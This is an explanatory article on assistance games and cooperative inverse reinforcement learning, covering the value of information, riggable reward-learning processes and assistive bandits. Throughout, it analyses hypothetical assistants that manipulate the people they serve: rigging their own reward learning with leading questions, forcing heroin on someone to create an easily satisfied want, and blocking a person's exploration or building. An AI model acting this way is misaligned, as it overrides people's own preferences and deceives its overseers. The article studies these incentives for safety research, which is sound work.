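# Incentives for AI assistants to make people's preferences predictable or easy to satisfy

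## What is an assistance game, and what does uncertainty about a person's wants cost?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI system both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is. Researchers use the model to work out when an assistant should act, when it should ask, and what a very capable assistant would have an incentive to do to the person it serves.

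An assistant has to order dinner for a woman it cannot reach. She wants either ramen or a salad, but the assistant does not know which. Its score is her enjoyment of the meal, so a wrong order lowers it. A record of her past orders would improve the score on average. The score would also improve if she came to want ramen every night. Developers intend the first kind of improvement. Whether the assistant has an incentive to bring about the second depends on the details of the game.

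### The rules

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, wrote down an early version. In their model a person picks a goal from a finite list, for instance one of the dishes she might cook, and then takes turns with an assistant that sees everything except the goal. Their person follows a fixed rule of behaviour and is in effect a piece of the environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the person into a second player, who may choose an action partly for what the assistant will learn from it. The name, CIRL for short, comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of working out from someone's behaviour which rewards they are pursuing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell later described CIRL to the podcast host Daniel Filan as the simplest base case of an assistance game. It has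 these parts:

- a set of states of the world (which restaurants are open, what is in the fridge);
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set of preference parameters, θ, each of which picks out one reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where s is the state and a^H and a^R are the person's and the assistant's actions;
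- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

θ is drawn at random once, at the start, and only the person sees it. In each round, the person and the assistant both see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, although the rules don't require either.

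### From choices to beliefs

Before the person has done anything, the assistant has only the starting distribution over θ, its prior. After each of her actions it multiplies the probability of every θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have acted as she did, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

b_t(θ) ∝ b_{t−1}(θ) · P(action | state, θ)

This is Bayes' rule, and the last factor is the assistant's model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the update depends on her entire policy, so the model has to include what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

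A common choice for that factor is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, person, who picks better options more often but makes mistakes:

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(λ · R_θ(a))

At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose she gets 10 from the dish she wants and 2 from the other, her taste stays the same from one evening to the next, and λ is 0.25. When she orders for herself, she picks the dish she wants 88% of the time. An assistant that starts out considering both preferences equally likely and sees her order ramen once becomes 88% confident that she prefers ramen.

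Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated robot infer rewards from the routes a simulated person took across a grid, and measured its regret, the reward it lost by not knowing θ. Regret was lowest for intermediate values of λ, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the routes, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that lead to the same best route.

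The formula is less accurate as a description of people. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models of people building houses in the game Minecraft. The two that assumed near-optimal pursuit of reward, one of them an approximation of the Boltzmann person, had prediction errors (cross-entropy with the real players' moves) of about 12 and 7. Models that imitated recorded play had errors of about 2. An assistant with a bad model of a person will misread her and may end up steering her as a result. A better model fixes that error, but an incentive to steer her can remain even with a perfect model. Neither the error nor the incentive is evidence about products already in use. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that recommender systems make their users more predictable is about such products.

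### How far anyone can solve these games

Finding the best strategy is hard. Fern and colleagues proved that their problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems in that class. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem with one decision-maker and a hidden state, and that the assistant can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. However, the number of possible actions in the reduced problem still grew exponentially with the number of values θ could take. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) addressed this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person has full information.

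For years, the solved examples of assistance games were tiny, with around ten possible goals in a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues tackled a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person has a house in mind, and the assistant helps build it without knowing the plan. Every correctly placed or removed block earns a point, and every wrong one loses a point. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did not help. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, part of the network predicts the goal and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. It built about 27% of the structure and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.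 These are good results for a goal fully specified in advance, but each participant built the same assigned house five times, so their own ideas of a nice house had no chance to develop.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and assistant approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. In this model, the person's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be settled before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist well for preferences that respond to earlier rounds, which are the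 ones an assistant could influence.

### Satisfiability and the loss from uncertainty

Suppose an assistant makes a single decision, and let R_θ(a) be the reward, after costs, when it takes action a for a person with parameter θ. If the assistant has only a belief about θ, the best it can do is take the action with the highest average reward under that belief. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) illustrates this with a puzzle involving doors and keys. An assistant that minimises average cost over the two likely goals keeps both reachable, while one that picks a likely goal at random and pursues it can lock the person out of the other.

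The value of that best action splits into two parts:

max_a E[R_θ(a)] = E[max_a R_θ(a)] − L

The left side is the reward the assistant can expect to achieve given what it knows. The first term on the right is average satisfiability, which is the highest reward anyone could reach for a person with a given θ, averaged over the assistant's belief about θ. L is the loss from uncertainty, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. The equation holds by the definition of L. L is never negative, because an assistant that knew θ could always copy the action of one that did not.

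If the assistant thinks she is equally likely to want ramen or salad, ordering either has an expected value of ½·10 + ½·2 = 6. Each want has a satisfiability of 10, so the average is 10 and L is 10 − 6 = 4. After the assistant sees her order ramen for herself and becomes 88% confident that she wants it, ordering ramen has an expected value of about 9, and L drops to about 1.

In the dinner example both wants are equally easy to satisfy, but in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some are easier to satisfy than others. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, for a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Satisfiability is 90 for someone who cares only for staples but 50 for someone who values both equally, since the robot is less productive when it splits its effort. The average over all θ is 67.8. Without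 information about the person's θ, the robot makes 50 of each, which has a value of 50, so L is 17.8.

Now suppose the person goes first and can make only two items. She makes two staples when θ is below ⅓, two paperclips when it is above ⅔, and one of each in between. If she makes two staples, θ could still be anywhere below ⅓, but 90 staples is the robot's best choice for that whole range, so L is zero. Averaged over her three possible choices, L falls from 17.8 to 1.1. A person who plays the game optimally helps even more. When θ is 0.49, two staples are worth slightly more to her than one of each, yet she makes one of each because the robot's better-informed choice then gains her far more than she gives up.

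### Three ways to a higher score

An assistant can raise its expected reward by learning θ. On average this lowers L but leaves average satisfiability unchanged, since finding out what a person wants doesn't change what they want. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant on this principle. It simulates possible answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after each, and asks only if the expected improvement over acting immediately outweighs the burden of asking. On a household-planning benchmark it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a policy trained for the task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often estimated no benefit from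 asking first. Language models played the users throughout, so the results are better evidence for the decision rule than for how well it would serve real households.

The assistant can also raise the score by changing θ, which may change both terms at once. If the dinner assistant could turn an undecided eater into a ramen lover, L would fall from 4 to zero. If the office robot could turn a person with balanced tastes into a staple enthusiast, satisfiability would rise from 50 to 90. The early models rule this out by assumption. Fern and colleagues state that the assistant cannot affect the person's goal, and in CIRL θ is static. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he doubts this assumption. He said it is simply wrong if θ stands for how someone feels from day to day, and that someone who has never had tea or coffee must try them before a choice between them reveals much.

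The remaining way is to restrict what the person can do or try. The noisily rational eater orders the wrong dish 12% of the time, so she gets about 9 on average when she chooses for herself. An assistant that is 95% sure she wants ramen expects 9.6 if it orders before she can. It might also keep her away from the new Ethiopian restaurant, where she could develop a taste it knows nothing about. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a cruder form of this problem, which came up while they were trying to get PPO to work. They tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, and they warn that this may give it an incentive to stop the person from building so that it can place more itself. They also note that training with this reward no longer solves an assistance game.

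Learning is the only one of the three that designers clearly want. The other two can be innocent (a friend who talks her into trying a new vegetable also changes θ), but they raise the score in the same way whether or not they are.

### When less uncertainty does not help

In one restricted model, it is nearly true that an assistant does better the less uncertain it is about the person, though this does not hold in general. Fern and colleagues study an assistant that offers help at each step and earns a point whenever the person accepts. An assistant that knew the goal would earn every point whatever the goal was, so all goals are equally easy to satisfy and only the loss from not knowing the goal varies. Fern and colleagues prove that a simple strategy makes, on average, no more wrong offers than the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty. With eight equally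 likely goals, that is at most three wrong offers on average.

Outside such models the shortcut fails in two ways. First, a wide spread of beliefs about θ may not reduce the assistant's value, as with the person who made two staples. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly criticize assistants that choose questions by how much uncertainty the answer removes, because such a question can score highly and have no bearing on the task. Second, lower uncertainty is sure to raise the assistant's value only if satisfiability stays the same. This second failure matters more for what an assistant might do to a person.

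Suppose the assistant is certain that the woman on the train wants bouillabaisse. The meal is worth 10 to her but takes 7 in money and trouble, which leaves 3, and L is zero. With the undecided ramen-or-salad eater, L is 4, but the assistant still expects 6. The office robot gets 50 with a person it knows for certain has θ = ½, the same as with a complete stranger. So an assistant that can affect what people want may gain by making someone harder to predict, if the new wants are easy enough to satisfy.

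## If the assistant cannot change what a person wants, does it still gain by steering?

The assistant gains nothing by steering if the person's preferences, θ, are fixed before the game begins and its model of her is right. It then gains by learning what she wants, and it cannot do better by choosing questions or actions that bias the answer. Researchers have argued since 2016 about how much this result depends on those two conditions.

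### Why a Bayesian assistant cannot push its own beliefs

Suppose the assistant takes an action a, such as asking a question, and then observes something, o. Bayes' rule has this consequence:

Σ_o P(o | a) · b(θ | o, a) = b(θ)

The left side is the average of the beliefs the assistant might end up with, each weighted by its probability. The right side is the belief it has now. They are equal because each term on the left is the joint probability of o and θ given a, and summing over o leaves the probability of θ, which a does not affect. This property is called conservation of expected evidence. If the assistant already expects an answer to make it more confident that she wants ramen, it should be more confident now.

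Suppose the woman on the train is equally likely to want ramen, worth 10 after costs, or bouillabaisse, worth 3 after costs, and the wrong dish is worth nothing. The assistant would score higher if she turned out to want ramen, so it considers asking, "You'd like ramen, wouldn't you?" People who want ramen say yes 98% of the time, and people who want bouillabaisse say yes 60% of the time, out of politeness. An assistant that knows these rates expects a yes 79% of the time. A yes raises its confidence that she wants ramen from 50% to only 62%, and a no lowers it to 5%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 50%.

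Average satisfiability behaves the same way. It is 6.5 before the question, 7.3 after a yes and 3.3 after a no, and the weighted average of 7.3 and 3.3 is 6.5. So when the assistant chooses what to observe before it acts, the identity from the previous section becomes:

expected reward after observing = E[max_a R_θ(a)] − (average L after observing)

Only the last term depends on what the assistant asks. If it asks nothing, it orders ramen and its expected reward is 5, so L is 1.5. The leading question raises the expected reward to 5.5, while a neutral question that both kinds of eater answer truthfully 95% of the time raises it to about 6.2. An assistant that maximises expected reward will therefore ask the neutral question, even though it would get more reward if the person loved ramen.

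Free information never raises L on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out a short proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Let f(j, k) be the probability of observation k multiplied by the expected value of act j once k is known. Someone who decides without looking has to pick the same act for every k and gets at most max_j Σ_k f(j, k). Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each k and gets Σ_k max_j f(j, k), which is at least as large. In the dinner example, ordering ramen contributes 4.9 if she says yes and 0.1 if she says no, while bouillabaisse contributes 0.9 and 0.6. The best total is 4.9 + 0.1 = 5 without looking and 4.9 + 0.6 = 5.5 after looking. Looking gains nothing only when one act is best for every observation. Torsell shows that the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931,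 and that Frank Ramsey had left one in an unpublished note.

Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to evidence that is itself uncertain, which matters for an assistant that may have misheard. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the result does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities, at least under the plausible decision theories for such agents. More important here, the unknown facts in Good's framework lie outside the agent's control. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without the presuppositions of the proof.

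### When asking settles the answer

Many systems that learn what people want have no θ that exists before they act. They have a rule for turning a record of events into a reward function, and the events include the system's own actions. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied what an agent does when it learns its reward function by such a rule and maximises the result at the same time. They sort the rules, which they call learning processes, by how much the agent can do to the outcome:

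- A process is *riggable* if the expected reward function at the end depends on the agent's policy.
- It is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same for every policy.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, so that the agent's observations only help it work out which environment it is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are not uninfluenceable.

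The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The banker's reward function is easier to maximise and yields 10, while the doctor's yields 1. The same learning rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

If the parents agree and are equally likely to agree on banker or doctor, the process is uninfluenceable, because there is a fact about which career is right and either parent will reveal it.

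If each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has a 50% chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But the process is still influenceable. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child becomes certain that banker is right if it asks the mother, and that doctor is right if it asks the father. No single fact about the family could make both conclusions correct.

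If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever career is right. Asking her is now worse under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, but the child still does it and collects 9, since the father's answer would lead to only 1. The researchers prove that choosing an action that is worse under every reward function is never optimal under an unriggable process, and that every riggable process leads to such a choice after some relabelling of its reward functions.

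In an assistance game, a child who believed that one career was already right for it, and who could predict both parents' answers, would learn nothing from hearing either answer. Its belief would stay at 50%, and it would avoid the penalty.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a grid of twelve squares. Money is one step north and a stethoscope one step south, each representing a career. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step lowers the reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The researchers took the mother's answer as the correct reward and compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would have said under a default policy. This change makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

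| What the parents would say | Type of process | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's word | Reward of the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Riggable | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Unriggable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
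| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent in the first row gives up reward for an answer it could have predicted. The agent whose parents both favour medicine is more worrying. It could easily find out that it has the harder goal, but it scores better by its own measure if it never asks. Good's theorem rules that out for an agent whose goal is set before it looks. The grid is tiny and the researchers built it to bring out these faults, so it is evidence about what such objectives reward, but not much evidence about how often real systems are set up this way.

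### An unriggable process can still go wrong

An agent can gain by steering even when its learning process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues give an example from chess. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the reward function without changing the colours, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The reward function has a 50% chance of favouring white with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will always make the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

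The trick works because unriggability constrains only the average reward function. The agent's reward also depends on which reward function goes with which situation, and the swap pairs "black should win" with the games in which the agent controls white. In an assistance game, the assistant cannot control this pairing, because the game draws the starting state and θ together before anyone moves.

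Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward function after every history. An agent's best behaviour depends only on those expected reward functions, so a chess player with the equivalent uninfluenceable process makes the swap too. The reward functions in the equivalent process can also be peculiar. For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction needs a world in which the right goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which nobody would recognise as something a parent might want for a child.

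### Can an optimal assistant rig an assistance game?

*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) began a long argument about whether CIRL escapes these problems. One commenter, in *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, thought the worry came from an odd model. The commenter thought it more natural to model what a person says as depending on preferences that already exist when the AI starts, so that making her say something different doesn't change what she wants.

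Armstrong has also described the worry using a CIRL game. Suppose the opening state gives no reward and leads to the same next states whatever the robot does, so its first action should be irrelevant. But suppose one of the available first actions is manipulative, such as giving the person a drug or very effective propaganda. If the robot takes that action, the person goes on to act as someone with a different parameter, θ′, would act. Otherwise she acts on θ. This could not happen if she followed the rules of CIRL, because she would play the best strategy for the θ she has. Armstrong objects that real people don't follow those rules.

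Now suppose the robot can predict how she will behave with and without the manipulation. It cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether what she does after the manipulation is a mistake, and a robot that could identify its own manipulative actions would not have this problem in the first place. If reward functions may depend on the whole history, the robot can conclude that she has had a single, more complicated parameter all along, one that gives the rewards of θ′ after the manipulation and those of θ without it. The robot is then formally learning a fixed reward function, but its first move determines whether θ or θ′ applies, and it will choose whichever is easier to satisfy.

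In 2020, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* by Armstrong argued that a prior over preferences is of little use without a "bridging law", an assumption that connects what people do with what they want. CIRL's usual bridging law is that the person knows her reward function and is noisily rational. Armstrong claimed that, under this law, the optimal policy can be to drug someone with heroin, because she will then want more heroin and ask for it, and that want is easy to satisfy.

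Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this depends on the assistant's design. Suppose the assistant has two parts, an estimator and an actor. The estimator updates its beliefs about the reward by a fixed rule and scores the whole episode under its final beliefs. The actor knows how the world works and tries to get a high score from the estimator. Shah agreed that this actor would do best by rigging the estimator.

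In the dinner example, suppose the estimator treats every answer as 95% likely to be truthful, however the assistant words the question. The actor has the correct figure for the leading question, which gets a yes 79% of the time. After a yes, the estimator puts 95% probability on ramen and values the order at 9.5. After a no, it values the bouillabaisse order at 2.85, so the average is about 8.1. The neutral question averages only 6.2, so the actor asks the leading one, and the meals it orders are actually worth 5.5 on average. The estimator's average belief in ramen has risen from 50% to 76%, which violates conservation of expected evidence. The actor could cause this shift only because it had information about the woman that the estimator lacked.

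Shah argued that an optimal CIRL policy has no such gap to exploit, because a single system does both jobs and maximises expected reward under the prior. CIRL assumes one true reward function, and rigging the learning would violate conservation of expected evidence, so it could not be optimal. He acknowledged that such an assistant might still do harm by mistake if its model of people is wrong. For example, it might give someone heroin to find out whether she likes it, conclude from her reaction that she does, and give her much more.

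In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong tried to show that an assistant with no such split could reach the same result. Suppose the assistant learns two facts about a woman. If it asks her whether she wants heroin, she says no. If it forces heroin on her and then asks, she says yes. Under the bridging law she knows her own reward function and is communicating it, so the assistant needs one function that explains both answers. The following would do:

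R = I_asked · R_no heroin + I_forced · R_heroin

Here I_asked is 1 if the assistant asks first, I_forced is 1 if it forces the drug on her first, and each is 0 otherwise. All parts of the assistant share this function, so no part is tricking another. If the craving is the easier want to satisfy, the best policy under this function is to force the drug on her. The assistant doesn't need to see her on heroin, because as soon as it can predict that she would say yes, Bayesian updating requires it to find a reward function that fits that answer.

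Armstrong argues against forbidding reward functions with conditions as a defence against steering, because ordinary wants have conditions too. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, and one can write the same preference without a condition, as a dislike of hunger. We would also insist on some conditional wants. A patient may want an operation if she consents to it and not otherwise, which gives the assistant a reason to talk her into consenting.

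Armstrong adds a case in which changing someone's mind seems fine. Strawberries make a man feel sick, but the AI knows that after a few tries they would become his favourite food, so it persuades him to try them. Most people would accept that, but not the same plan with heroin. They also would not want an AI that prevented every change of taste. For a sufficiently powerful AI, arguing and forcing may be almost indistinguishable. Armstrong concludes that someone has to write the difference into the bridging law, and that doing so means solving most of the problem of what human preferences are.

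Charlie Steiner, another participant, pointed out that CIRL assumes a cooperative person who knows what she wants and would try to signal this to the AI. Armstrong agreed that this makes CIRL slightly safer than just observing people, because she can tell the AI not to give her heroin. He thought this advantage would disappear with a very capable AI, which could predict when she would object and act before she could.

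Both had conceded a good deal by the end. In a note added to his post, Armstrong said he had misunderstood Shah's point. He accepted that there is no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things truly beyond the AI's influence, but warned that some rules only appear to meet this condition. For example, an AI might start out 50–50 on whether to produce cake or death, and update on what its programmer says. It seems to have a prior and an update rule, but death is easier to produce than cake, and the AI can rig the result by getting the programmer to say "death".

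Shah said he had claimed only that an optimal policy won't rig the learning relative to the game's prior, not that writing down an assistance game makes a system safe. He agreed that updating on the assumption that people are rational is probably unsafe, and said that "assistance games don't even come close to addressing" the strawberry problem.

I think Shah is right about the game, and Armstrong is right that the game settles little when its model of people is wrong. In the heroin case, θ never changes as far as the assistant can tell, and the assistant has not steered its own beliefs. It has attributed to the woman a reward function she does not have, an error that a better model of her would remove. The two-part assistant, by contrast, has an incentive to mislead its own estimator. The woman may not care about this distinction, but designers should, because the two faults need different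 repairs.

### Tastes that change on a schedule

People's wants change, so a guarantee that held only if they stayed the same would be of limited use. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a guarantee doesn't need this condition. In their repeated game, the person's wants, θ, can change from round to round in any way, as long as nothing that happens during play affects the sequence.

Their guarantee limits assistance regret, the amount by which the players fall short of 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. With their algorithms, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of strategy, regret grows only as √T. The assistant can track the person's strategy without seeing θ because the person's algorithm rarely changes strategy and the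 assistant's adapts quickly.

The assistant can't affect the sequence of tastes, so it can't raise its reward by steering them. If it could, regret would be a poor safeguard, because it is measured against the best strategy for the tastes that actually occurred. An assistant that had turned an adventurous eater into someone who wants ramen every night would be compared only with the best strategy for that new taste, so it would have almost no regret.

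In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the assumption and let an adversary choose what the person wants in each round after seeing all earlier play. Suppose there are three possible wants, the person has two signals, and the pair scores a point whenever the assistant names the right want. Whatever sequence the adversary picks, at least one want comes up in at most a third of the rounds. A fixed code that ignores that want would have been right in at least two-thirds of them.

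The players can't know in advance which want to ignore, and the adversary exploits this. They choose their strategies independently in each round, given the history. If the assistant is more than 50% likely to name each of the first two wants correctly, each of those wants needs its own signal. Neither signal is then likely to mean the third want, so the adversary picks that one. There is therefore always a want that the pair gets right at most half the time, and they fall behind the benchmark by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. With five wants and four signals, the best fixed code is right at least 80% of the time, and even 63% of that is slightly more than half, so the weaker guarantee fails too.

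This result shows that no learning method can guarantee low regret in every game if tastes may respond to play, so the assumption that they don't does more than simplify the proof. But it is a worst-case result with nature as the opponent, and people's tastes are not chosen to defeat their assistants. It also does not show that an assistant would steer anyone's tastes.

The safety result therefore assumes that the assistant cannot change θ and that the assistant's model of how wants lead to behaviour is right. The model is likely to be wrong for someone who is still finding out what she likes, since she does not yet know her own θ. Keeping θ out of reach is also hard. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance.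 Yet most people would want to keep the ability to tell an assistant halfway through that it has misunderstood what they were after.

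## When does an assistant gain by cutting short a person's exploration?

An assistant gains by cutting short a person's exploration when its objective includes too few of the later rounds in which she would benefit from her discoveries. It may also do so by mistake, because it assumes she already knows what she likes. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes this assumption, but people mostly find out whether they like Ethiopian food by eating it.

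### The assistive multi-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly picks one of several arms, and each arm pays out at random from its own fixed distribution. To earn the most in total, the player must divide her pulls between the arm that has paid best so far and arms she knows little about.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, put an assistant between the player and the machine. The arms stand for things a person might like, and the payouts for how much she enjoys them. Each round goes as follows:

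1. The person asks for an arm, based on which arms have been pulled so far and what each one paid.
2. The assistant sees her request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and receives the payout. The assistant never sees the payout.

So θ, the list of payout distributions, is still fixed before play begins, but neither player knows it. The person learns about it from the payouts, and the assistant learns about it only from what she asks for. Chan and colleagues score the pair by its regret relative to always pulling the best arm:

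regret = Σ_k (μ* − μ_k) · T_k

Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm, μ_k is the average payout of arm k, and T_k is the number of times the assistant has pulled arm k. The pair is *consistent* if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The assistant can always do as well as the person would alone by pulling whichever arm she asks for. It can do better if she explores badly, for example by settling too early or leaving an arm that suits her. Chan and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone organise a desk while she is still experimenting with the layout. The robot might show her an arrangement that is better for her posture and that she would never have tried.

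### A night at the Ethiopian restaurant

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples eats out every evening, and a meal is worth 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't. She enjoys 60% of her meals at the usual ramen place. She has never been to the new Ethiopian restaurant, where she would enjoy either 90% or 10% of her meals, with equal probability.

Her first Ethiopian meal has an expected value of ½·0.9 + ½·0.1 = 0.5, which is 0.1 less than ramen. If she enjoys it, the probability that the restaurant suits her rises from 50% to 90%, and later meals there are worth 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82 on average. If she doesn't enjoy it, she goes back to ramen at 0.6. The two outcomes are equally likely, so if she settles after one visit, that visit adds ½·(0.82 − 0.6) = 0.11 to the average value of every later evening. Over n evenings, she gains this much compared with eating ramen throughout:

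−0.1 + 0.11·(n − 1)

The assistant's gain from the visit to the Ethiopian restaurant is −0.1 over one evening, 0.01 over two and 5.29 over fifty. If she is curious and asks to go there, an assistant with a horizon of one evening books ramen instead and scores 0.1 more. An assistant with a horizon of two or more evenings lets her go, and suggests the visit if she doesn't think of it herself. An assistant that discounts later rewards and has no final evening does the same only if its discount factor exceeds about 0.48.

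The crossover comes later for someone who is already fairly content. If she enjoyed 75% of her ramen meals, the visit would lose 0.25 that evening and gain only 0.035 on each later evening, so the assistant would need a horizon of nine evenings to benefit from allowing it. Even an assistant with a long horizon blocks a first visit on the last evening it counts. This serves her well if there are no later evenings. But an assistant that optimises a month of dinners would block a first visit on the thirtieth evening even though the visit could improve her later dinners.

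Now suppose the assistant believes that she already knows which restaurant suits her better and asks for it 90% of the time. It never suggests a visit to the Ethiopian restaurant, however far ahead it plans, because it assumes she would learn nothing from one. Each request she makes shifts its odds by a factor of nine towards the restaurant she names, so it books the Ethiopian restaurant only if she has asked for it more often than for ramen. After twenty evenings of ramen, it treats her first request for the Ethiopian restaurant as a mistake and books ramen again. She would have to ask 21 times before it agreed, so in practice she never gets to try the restaurant.

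The two assistants behave alike, but the first needs a longer horizon and the second needs a better model of the woman. Neither fix is enough if the visit could also change what she wants, because an assistant with a long horizon and an accurate model may still gain by preventing the visit.

### How an assistant can freeze a learner

Counting requests works well for someone who knows her tastes. Chan and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that if her requests are independent from round to round and she asks for the best arm most often, an assistant that always pulls the most requested arm has a total regret that stays bounded however long they play. If she asks for the better of two arms 90% of the time and it pays 0.3 more on average, the bound is 0.3 / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.75. In an ordinary bandit, where the player has to learn from payouts, every strategy has some set of payouts for which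 its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Proposition 4 pairs the same assistant with someone who is still learning. One of two arms, like the ramen, has an average payout that she knows, and the other is uncertain. She is greedy, meaning she always asks for the arm that looks best on the payouts so far. Suppose that in some round she asks for the known arm and the assistant's count also favours it. The assistant pulls the known arm, so she learns nothing about the other one and asks for the known arm again. Her request adds to the count, and neither of them ever switches. Chan and colleagues show that when the uncertain arm is better, the pair can get stuck this way with positive probability, so their average regret never shrinks to zero.

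A greedy learner can get stuck on the worse option even if no assistant interferes. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example of a learner who has tried two arms once each, with possible rewards of 0 or 1. If the better arm gave 0 and the worse one gave 1, she never returns to the better arm. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that such failures occur for a wide range of short-sighted behaviour, including some that is mildly optimistic or pessimistic about uncertain arms. So one could say that the assistant in Proposition 4 only fails to help someone who would have got stuck anyway.

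That defence fails for a slightly erratic person. Suppose she usually asks for the arm with the best record but picks at random one time in ten. Alone, she would eventually try the Ethiopian restaurant by chance, and she would go back if she liked it. The vote-counting assistant treats her random requests as mistakes and overrides them, which prevents the only exploration she does.

Recommender systems can produce a similar loop without overriding anyone. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a user who learns what she likes from the items she consumes. A small bias in past recommendations biases what she learns, which in turn biases the choices the system learns from. Even if the system offers her the best item, she may turn it down because her estimate of it is poor, and then she never improves the estimate. The paper's method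 handles such a user, but its guarantee weakens the more slowly she learns. If her estimates never converge, the system's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Proposition 2 shows that an assistant can avoid the freeze if the person is noisily greedy, meaning that she asks most often for the arm with the best average payout so far. The assistant reserves some rounds in advance for each arm and pulls that arm in those rounds whatever she asks for. The reserved rounds become rarer over time but never stop. In all other rounds, the assistant pulls the arm she has requested most often.

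Because she keeps sampling every arm, her averages approach the true ones. The best arm becomes her most frequent request, so the assistant can identify it by counting her requests. The reserved rounds make up a shrinking share of the total, so the average regret goes to zero. The only difference between this assistant and the one that froze the greedy learner is that this one schedules trials. The guarantee of zero average regret covers only the long run and doesn't limit how many poor dinners she has first.

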